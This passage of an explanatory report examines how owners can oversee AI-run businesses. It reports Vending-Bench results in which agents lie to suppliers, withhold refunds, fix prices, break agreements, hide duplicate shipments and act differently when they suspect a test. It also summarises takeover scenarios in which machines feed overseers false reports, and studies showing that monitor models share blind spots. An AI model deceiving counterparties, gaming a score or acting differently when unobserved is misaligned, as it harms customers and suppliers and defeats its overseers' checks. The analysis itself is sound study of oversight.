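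The messages must be out of the agent's reach, and promises made by phone need a recording or a written follow-up. A business much larger than Andon's seven vending machines would need software to search the messages for promises. That software should also have access to the accounts and the list of available stock, because Andon's monitoring models missed things when they were given only a few messages at a time.

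Stopping an agent from creating credit in a chat would be safer still. The shop could issue credit only through software that records each customer's balance and enforces a limit. With a limit of $50 per customer, Ben could have bought one of his 1,000 credits. The owners could see the total credit beside the bank balance, although a customer might still argue that the shop should honor what its agent had written.

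Owners may soon have to make these choices without Andon's staff watching the conversations. In September 2026 Andon announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to AI agents with access to email, phones and banking. Pion is still a research preview with a waiting list. Owners will probably think of requiring approval for large payments, but to stop Ben's deal, somebody would have had to approve the agent's reply before he saw it.

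## Vending-Bench and a balance raised by deception and price-fixing

The agents in Andon's real shops mostly went wrong by trying to please people. But in Vending-Bench, a simulated business that Andon uses to test new models, some agents have lied to suppliers, kept money they owed to customers and fixed prices with competitors. Most owners would presumably forbid this, but it can raise the bank balance, which the test uses as the agent's score. Vending-Bench therefore shows fairly directly what happens when people judge a business by the one figure that a custodian can confirm.

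### A year, a machine and 500 dollars

In the first version of *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), an agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each task is simple, but a run lasts more than 20 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). Every model had some runs that went off course, for instance after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. The test also measures whether a model can acquire capital, which an AI would need in many hypothetical dangerous scenarios.

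In Vending-Bench 2, an agent gets $500 and one simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that this version added cheating suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also made the agent's money at the end of the year the only score. Andon normally averages this score over five runs per model and ranks the models by that average.

In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location, and they can email each other, trade and send money. They know their competitors are AI agents, but human names hide which model is which. Customers almost always buy whatever is cheapest. An agent can report a competitor to management, but in the July 2026 tests reports got only an automatic reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and management never stepped in.

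Balances from the two versions are not comparable, because competitors in the Arena take customers and push prices down. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both mistakenly present $11,182 as what Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 earned against competitors. It earned that amount alone, with no competitors to make or break agreements with.

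### Balances and conduct in 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February with an average balance of $8,017.59 when running alone, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The previous best was $5,478.16, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.6 falsely promised suppliers that it would buy only from them and invented quotes from their competitors. According to Inc., it offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then reconsidered and kept the money. In its year-end note, the model praised its own "Refund Avoidance". In the Arena, it formed a cartel with competitors to fix prices, and the price of water rose to $3. It also steered competitors to expensive suppliers, according to Futurism.

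Its successor, Opus 4.7, did much the same and earned $10,937 working alone. Opus 4.8 then seemed to reverse the trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports some price-fixing, though less than before, and none of the deception that Andon had found in earlier models. Opus 4.8 also earned much less, mostly because it ran the business badly. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also paid suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did and often left its machine nearly empty.

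Claude Fable 5, tested in June, went back to lying to suppliers. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it earned less than Opus 4.7 when running alone, and in the Arena it finished behind both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. It was the only one of the three to propose fixing prices. Because this result came from only five runs, Andon did 24 runs in a separate business simulation. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. The difference is suggestive, but if the 13 cartel runs had been split between the two models by chance, one model would still have had nine or more about one time in ten.

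Opus 5 followed in July with $11,182. In the Arena, it made about $7,000 and lost to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made about $7,400. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came third with about $3,200. These figures come from the Japanese site TechFeed. Opus 5 invented bids from rival suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

Andon Labs tested three more models in September. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no price-fixing but found that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. xAI's Grok 4.7 had a written policy of keeping quiet when a supplier sent the same shipment twice. In the Arena, GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, while Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 averaged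 $7,930.

The table gives only the balances that models earned alone. The conduct comes from both versions, since an agent cannot fix prices without competitors.

| Model | Average balance alone | Conduct in either version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Broken refund promise, lies to suppliers, price-fixing |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Much the same |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Some price-fixing, no deception found |
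| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Lies to suppliers, price-fixing |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented bids, ignored complaints, broken truces |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Refunds paid, price floor proposed and then undercut |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Unpaid goods kept |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Duplicate shipments concealed |

Small gaps in the middle column mean little. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the averages for Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 differ by only $245, while their margins are plus or minus $2,094 and $1,181. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranks first on the same page with $15,515, but the ranking does not show how it treated its suppliers and customers.

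### Why the agents made pacts and broke them

In the July Arena runs, the agents briefly agreed on a minimum price for drinks, which cost them $1.50 each. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the $2.15 minimum, then undercut it by selling drinks for $2.14.

The arithmetic makes both steps attractive. In a simple example, two machines serve 100 customers, who always choose the cheaper one or split evenly if the prices are equal.

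- If both agents charge $2.15, each earns 50 × $0.65 = $32.50.
- If one charges $2.14, it gets every customer and earns 100 × $0.64 = $64.
- If a price war takes both down to $1.60, each earns 50 × $0.10 = $5.

Each agent earns far more with a pact than in a price war, and more still if it breaks the pact first.

Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and matched its lower price, and Sol asked management to punish Opus 5. Opus 5 then proposed that each agent sell different products. It turned down another price floor because it thought agreeing to one might break the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law, though that law also restricts agreements between competitors to divide up a market. Later it offered a truce while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting the others on its most profitable products.

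Andon counted 11 agreements that Opus 5 broke, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. After dropping one agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 did not mention doing so for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi. The count is good evidence that Opus 5 deceived its competitors, but it is a poor measure of harm to customers, who pay more while a price-fixing agreement holds and usually gain when it collapses. One agreement that Opus 4.8 joined raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent, and Opus 4.8 later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly".

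### What the bank would confirm

All these balances are accurate. If Vending-Bench had a real bank, the bank could confirm Opus 4.6's balance to the cent. In the two-machine example, the pact raises each agent's deposits from $80 to $107.50 for the same 50 drinks. An agent that honestly raised its price because the drinks were popular could have the same bank statement.

If one agent paid another to keep its prices up, the bank's records would show the payment, and a checker should look into money sent to a competitor with no goods in return. But the agents set the $2.15 price floor by email, with no payment for the bank to record.

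The bank's records would be much better at exposing Opus 4.8's mistakes. The $9,000 "membership" is a large payment to a supplier, and an owner who saw it would ask what the business got for it. An owner who reads only bank statements will therefore tend to notice when an agent has been cheated, but not when it cheats others.

If the owner also uses the balance to decide which agent to keep, the choice favors whatever behavior raised the balance. Suppose two agents trade equally well and each owes customers $500 in refunds, but only one pays. That agent finishes the year $500 behind, so the owner keeps the other, even without wanting a dishonest agent.

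Withholding refunds had only a small effect on the balance in the July runs. Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 across six Arena runs, about $1.42 per run, while Sol refunded $655, about $109 per run. If Opus 5 had owed its customers as much as Sol paid, keeping the money would have added about $108 per run to a balance of roughly $7,000. False quotes and price agreements could have added more, because they change the margin on every item, but the published balances do not separate their effect from that of ordinary good trading.

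### One refund of $3.50

Opus 4.6's broken promise left evidence in three places:

- The customer's complaint identified the purchase that went wrong.
- The agent's reply promised $3.50.
- The bank's list of payments had no $3.50 to that customer.

None of these records would worry an owner who saw it alone. Some customers complain without good reason, a promise to pay looks like good service, and a bank statement does not list payments that nobody ordered. To find the debt, a checker has to match all three by customer name, amount and date.

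The checker also has to start with the messages, allow perhaps two weeks for each promised refund, and then look for the payment. Someone who instead starts with the bank's list and looks for the complaint behind each refund will find that every payment was justified, but will miss the refund that the agent never sent. Some apparent gaps will be harmless, for example if the agent sent a replacement or combined two refunds in one transfer. The customer can usually clear this up and has every reason to answer.

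Opus 5's conduct is a little harder to judge because it ignored complaints without promising anything. In one run, it reasoned that leaving refund emails unanswered would save money and tokens and carry no clear penalty. The checker would have to compare the complaint with the payment list and use the sales record to decide whether the customer deserved a refund.

Detecting the deception of suppliers requires other records. A checker could compare an agent's claim about a competitor's offer with the offers in its inbox. Comparing deliveries with payments would reveal GPT-6 Sol's unpaid goods, and the supplier would probably confirm the debt. In Grok's case, the checker would need to compare deliveries with orders, because a supplier that had sent a shipment twice by mistake might not know it had.

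Checking refunds, at least, need not take much work. If an agent had left half of its promised refunds unpaid, a checker who traced ten of the promised refunds at random would almost certainly find an unpaid one.

### Told to do whatever it takes

The agents' instructions were to do "whatever it takes" to maximize the balance. An owner who gives that order and means it has chosen the consequences, so the agent's conduct is not drift, though it still harms customers and suppliers. To that extent, the objection that the agents only followed orders is right.

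But most owners who said this to a human manager would not expect him to withhold customers' refunds. The order alone also doesn't explain the behavior, because models given the same order acted differently. GPT-5.5 refunded every customer who complained about a faulty item, while Opus 4.7 received hundreds of such requests and paid none.

Agents can collude even without the word "whatever" in their instructions. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulation of eight-round auctions in which every model tested used a chat channel to agree on price floors, although no instruction suggested it.

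Clearer instructions would probably help. TechRepublic cites a separate test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which an explicit rule against coercion reduced the worst behavior in all the models tested. An owner could add similar rules about refunds and competitors, but would still need to read the agent's messages to find out whether it followed them.

### Agents that suspect a test

Some of the agents clearly suspected that the people they dealt with weren't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". An agent that believes this may act differently in a real shop, so Vending-Bench is weak evidence of how often these models would cheat when running real businesses. The misconduct in Andon's real shops seems to have been milder, though the models there were older.

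Suspecting a simulation does not always make an agent behave worse. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down a price agreement because it expected the simulation to punish it, and Andon thinks that fear of consequences, more than ethics, explains most of its refusals. Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon tried to make it. Andon speculates that the model decided which acts to refuse by how easily someone could detect them. If so, an owner who checks only the balance leaves such an agent free to do anything that does not lower it.

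A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, recalled details from the benchmark's paper, such as how the simulation sets demand for each product, according to a post by Andon that the Chinese outlet 新智元 covered in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished 12th.

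Real suppliers also go bankrupt and real customers complain, so an agent with Fable 5.2's suspicions might take a real business for a test. According to TechFeed, Petersson also says nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from real work. If a model cheats only when it thinks its customers are imaginary, real customers are safe from its cheating only if it never mistakes them for imaginary ones.

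Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 sounds more reassuring, finding "no new concerning alignment properties" in the model. This contradicts Andon's results less than it seems to, because earlier Claude models had already lied to suppliers and fixed prices. TechFeed adds that Anthropic used standard audits, while the Arena combines a profit target, competitors and weak supervision. The Arena is closer to an AI-run shop whose owner looks only at the bank account.

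### Honest agents that made more money

The data do not show that the worst conduct earns the most. Sol paid far more in refunds than Opus 5 and still beat it in the Arena. GPT-5.5 had earlier beaten Opus 4.7 there and paid its refunds, though it joined some price agreements. Fable 5 proposed all the cartels in its Arena runs and came last.

Opus 4.8 is not clear evidence that honesty costs money either, because an agent can refuse to lie to suppliers and still recognize a fraudulent one. In a post listed by Backlist, Petersson noted that Anthropic had also reported in its system card for Opus 4.8 that the model was vulnerable to hostile agents. To measure what honesty costs, Andon would have to run the same model with and without a rule against deception and compare the balances.

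Models could also earn much more by trading better. Epoch AI cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. At that level, a hundred dollars of unpaid refunds would hardly affect the score.

So agents that behave badly do not consistently end with higher balances, but the balance includes no penalty for bad conduct either. An owner who chose between Sol and Opus 5 by their July Arena balances would have picked Sol, which paid its customers $655. An owner who compared their solo balances, $9,619 for Sol and $11,182 for Opus 5, would have picked Opus 5, which paid its customers $8.54 in the Arena. The owner would do better to first check a sample of each agent's complaints, supplier emails and messages to competitors, and then compare balances only among the agents that pass.

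## Scenarios in which the accounts are right and humans have lost direction

Reading an agent's emails and complaints helps only while people can still follow what the business is doing. Three published scenarios describe automated economies in which people no longer can, though for most of each story the money is where the accounts say it is. None of this has happened. The scenarios also aren't about custody, so what a custodian would report at each stage is an inference from the events they describe.

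### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells several versions of one story. Competing companies buy software that first advises managers and then replaces them, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated firms increasingly trade with one another until they form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. They also sell people plentiful goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to argue in court that they do harm. Their boards can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. When people finally agree that the firms are working against them, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms then use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need to survive.

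In one version, banks run by people are too slow, so the firms switch to purely digital currencies and auditors lose the paper trail. In another, some banks automate and keep up. Governments demand detailed reports on the firms' spending and how it benefits society, but some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind.

| Stage of the story | Custodian's report if firms leave the banks | Custodian's report if the banks automate |
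|---|---|---|
| Software replaces managers and staff | Higher balances, lower wages, large retirement payments | The same |
| Firms trade mainly with one another | More payments to other automated firms | The same |
| Human-run banks become too slow | Accounts almost empty | Every payment, correctly recorded |
| Boards lose track of whom the firms serve | Little or nothing | Large balances and a full list of payments |
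| People can no longer stop the firms | Little or nothing | Large balances and a full list of payments |

If the firms leave the banks, a board can at least see the accounts emptying and ask where the assets have gone. If the banks automate, the board could get an earlier warning from the payment record. Suppose a firm used to pay people $60 of every $100 it spent, as wages or dividends, and now pays them $5. Its profits may look excellent, but a bank that knows who its customers are could confirm that the share paid to people had fallen. The board would still have to decide whether this was bad, because the share would also fall at an honest firm that had automated its factories.

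Critch thinks both versions end the same way because the outcome depends little on who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where if one member gets distracted, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Competition has a similar effect in his story because it favors faster firms, whether the banks disappear or automate. He therefore expects that correcting or closing a single company would not be enough to change the outcome.

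The story assumes this, so it is not evidence for it, and there is good reason to doubt it. A firm that wanted to serve its shareholders could automate everything, trade as fast as its rivals and still pay out the profits. In the story, the firms' real objectives are hidden in "large and opaque networks of parameters", so they have probably drifted from their owners' wishes before the web forms. Shareholders could partly test for this drift, because a dividend that reaches their own bank account is hard to fake. But a firm could pay dividends for years just to keep its board from objecting. Critch takes no position on how fast such a story could unfold, and considers its problems tractable.

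### Account balances that keep going up

Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) begins with a boom in which machines design factories, invest money and audit one another. People soon cannot judge the designs or the investments directly, so they judge them by results, such as whether the balances in their accounts go up.

A custodian could catch the first failures. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money, and the client finds out only when he tries to withdraw. An independent custodian of the fund's assets could have told him much sooner that they were missing. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter despite having no real revenue. The factory's bank could have confirmed that no customer had paid.

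People in the story respond sensibly by penalizing the machines for any fraud discovered later, auditing the auditors and installing more cameras. The machines learn to make sure nothing ever looks wrong. For a long time this works, and an honest custodian would confirm that people's investments exist. But most people don't know what they are invested in or why. A statement might correctly list 100 shares in a company that makes parts for factories that make parts for other factories, without the shareholder knowing what any of it is for.

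At the end of the scenario, the machines corrupt or destroy the sensors and permanently feed the system false reports that all is well. A custodian's records might outlast a camera, especially if the custodian kept them on systems the machines had not built. But by then the machines stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, so a correct statement would not help.

Christiano also describes a variation in which an AI behaves well in training to gain power for some other purpose. It would only have to stop people from taking back the resources it controlled. It would not need to corrupt any sensors, so the custodian's report could stay accurate to the end.

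He expects the alignment problem to be easier than it is in the story, society to cope less well and the outcome to be better. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He also thinks the story would be much less frightening if the changes took longer, because people would have time to solve the problems.

### Owning more and deciding less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people largely because they need them as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. It starts from measured shares of American GDP, of which labor has received about 60 percent for over a century and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. It predicts that if AI systems replace people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve the public, even if no AI system plots against anyone.

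In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose influence. Suppose households own $80 of an economy's $100 in assets. Years later, total assets have grown to $1,600, and households own $160. Their custodians would correctly confirm that their holdings had doubled, but their share would have fallen from 80 percent to 10 percent.

In the harsher outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If the prices of these resources had quadrupled in the example, $160 would buy half as much as $80 did before. A custodian's report shows how much money a household has but doesn't show whether that is still enough to heat its home.

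The paper proposes some measures that would show more, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount they spend without supervision. Custodians could help measure the spending if each AI agent had its own login. They could do little to measure the share of decisions, because a human shareholder who approves everything an AI adviser recommends is still recorded as the owner.

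Ownership also does not guarantee power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. A perfect register of land titles would not have shown this, because an aristocrat could keep all their land while factories made land less important.

States might change in a similar way. A government funded by taxes on AI profits needs its citizens' work less, much as governments with large oil revenues do. If it also pays most citizens' incomes, it gains power over them. Their banks would report that the payments had arrived, but not that the government had gained this power.

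The authors suggest limiting what AI systems may own, and custodians could enforce such a limit by refusing to open accounts for them. But the authors expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries would profit from evading them. Their argument also depends on continued progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they share the assumption that technological progress will be uninterrupted. If progress stalled while firms still needed many human workers, those workers would keep much of their influence.

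### Power that has no account

A custodian controls an asset only if the organization cannot use it without the custodian's cooperation. Cash and shares meet this condition, but much of what makes the firms in these stories powerful does not.

Because know-how is easy to copy, a custodian could store a firm's designs, or even the AI model that runs it, and confirm that the stored copy matched the original, while the firm went on using its own. People's know-how matters too, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills that machines will soon take over. If the last engineers who can run a power station by hand retire, its owners may still have the deeds and the cash but no way to operate it without the software.

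Similarly, a custodian holding a signed contract cannot keep the supplier willing to sign the next one. In the production web, firms prosper because they make deals with one another very quickly, and owners who replaced a firm's software with human managers would immediately lose that advantage. Some deals might not involve a payment, like the price agreements in Vending-Bench.

Political influence leaves a few traces in the accounts, such as payments to lobbyists. In another version of Critch's story, software organizations that trade for themselves run anonymous news sites. Many homeowners receive free cars, yachts and sometimes houses, which discourages them from supporting regulation. A bank could confirm the purchase of a yacht, but not whether the homeowner who received it had stopped complaining to the government.

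An organization's most important kind of power may be other people's dependence on it. Suppose a toy seller and a company that runs a city's water pumps each have $5 million in the bank. Their bank statements could be identical, but the water company would be much harder for its owners to stop because the city depends on it.

### Freezing a firm that people need

Owners can still control a firm they do not understand if its cash and securities sit with an outsider who obeys them. They can tell the custodian to stop all payments, or they can withdraw the money. A board that cannot tell whether its firm serves people could freeze the accounts first and investigate afterwards. Even a very capable AI manager would then have trouble paying for electricity, parts or lobbyists. A better audit lacks this advantage, because it helps only people who can understand the results.

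The scenarios suggest three ways for this power to fail:

- In the version of the production web where firms leave the banks, there is little left to freeze.
- In the version where the banks automate, the money is still there, but governments cannot shut the firms down without a civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them to survive.
- In Christiano's story, people can still shut everything down quite late, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

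These costs are part of the stories, and nobody has measured them. But a simple calculation shows why they would matter. Let *p* be the probability that a firm has drifted, *L* the loss that the owners would prevent by freezing it if it has, and *C* the cost of the freeze. Freezing is worthwhile if

- *p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose *L* is $100 million. If a freeze costs $2 million, the owners should act on a suspicion of just over 2 percent. If the city now depends on the firm and a freeze costs $60 million, they should wait until they are more than 60 percent sure. The custodian would obey the same order in either case, but the owners would be much less likely to give it in the second. A firm that people depend on may also be able to do more harm, which would raise *L* and lower the threshold again. But the cost of a freeze is immediate and easy to see, while the harm from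 drift is uncertain and may come years later.

A freeze on the water company would also hurt residents who own no shares in it, and they could reasonably ask a court or the government to lift it. The harm can spread to another firm's customers too, as it did when Bitfinex had trouble withdrawing its money and drew on Tether's reserve.

Owners can limit the disruption of stopping a firm by preparing for it. They could give the custodian a list of payments that continue during a freeze, such as wages, fuel and safety repairs, so that it blocks only new investment and new contracts. They could also pay another company to be ready to take over, as Vervent was for Tricolor's loans. A water company would need a backup that could run the pumps, and occasional rehearsals would test whether it could.

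One firm's preparation does little about competition. If every other firm keeps running at full speed, an owner who pauses may lose customers and never recover them. Owners would need to agree to pause together, or governments would have to make them. In Critch's story, this kind of agreement fails.

### A custodian that runs on the same model

Freezing a firm also depends on the custodian carrying out the order and reporting honestly. In one version of the production web, the banks are highly automated too. A firm and a custodian that use the same model could share blind spots, as Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and its AI manager seemed to.

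There is now a fair amount of evidence on how often language models fail together, though none of it comes from custodians. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two large sets of multiple-choice answers and a third set of ratings that they collected themselves:

- On one leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers.
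- On another, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. The figure was 60 percent, against 33 percent by chance.
- In the third, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their departures from human ratings were also correlated.

Models from the same company agreed more on their errors in both leaderboard datasets. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a custodian cannot get much independence just by choosing a good model from another supplier. When the study used some models to grade others, the graders tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. A custodian's model could make the same kind of mistake when checking a firm's documents.

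Newer models do not seem to have solved the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. On 400 pairs, the models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. (A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's errors say nothing about another's, and 1 would mean that they always fail together.) The paper estimates how many independent judges would supply as much information as *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ:

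- *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = about 1.4

Three judges from three companies provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would. This figure does not predict how accurate their majority vote will be.

Adding more models does not remove the errors that all of them share. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on 5.2 percent of the problems, about 2.5 times the rate that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. That 5.2 percent is only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

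Other studies have found correlations of different strengths. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 everyday calculations, which are closer to a custodian's work, and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between the models' patterns of right and wrong answers. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, although eight other models correlated at about 0.90. Some pairs of good models may therefore be fairly independent, but someone has to test each pair on the work it will do.

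### How much of this applies to custody

Banks normally calculate account balances with ordinary software that adds up deposits and withdrawals, so a language model's failure on a law exam would not change the total. Whether an asset exists is the simplest thing a custodian confirms, and it is therefore the least exposed to these errors, as long as models cannot edit the ledger.

The risk is greater where a model has to use judgment, for example to decide whether a payment order is genuine or whether a contract gives a lender a claim on the account. Suppose a firm's model and its custodian's model each misjudge 8 percent of 10,000 difficult documents, and assume that each document calls for a yes or a no. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 64 documents. If the errors correlate at 0.56, as in the test of three leading judges, the expected number is

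- 10,000 × (0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92) = about 476

The firm makes 800 errors in either case. An independent custodian would catch about 736 of them, and a correlated one about 324. These error rates come from judging chatbot answers, so the figures for bank documents could be much better or worse.

Shared mistakes are also hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when similar models fail together, the result can look like real agreement. If both models accept a forged letter as genuine, the firm's books will match the custodian's reply, and an auditor comparing them will find nothing wrong.

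These studies provide evidence about shared mistakes but not shared dishonesty, because none tested whether models would conspire. A firm's model and a custodian's model could give the same wrong answers without communicating. They could also fail in ways no quiz would reveal, for instance if both had learned in training to avoid bad news, like the machines in Christiano's story.

Using a different supplier's model as a precaution may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different providers as between those from the same one. Adding five small, weaker open models to six leading ones did more, raising the group's evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But accuracy did not rise to match, and the three best judges voting together were still right more often than the larger group, 93.3 percent of the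 time against 91.5 percent.

A custodian would be safer if it kept balances in simple software that no language model can change and had a person or a separately designed system review unusual orders and claims. The owners could also have someone send the firm and the custodian a few forged documents. If both accept the same forgeries, the owners should not treat agreement between the two on other documents as independent confirmation.
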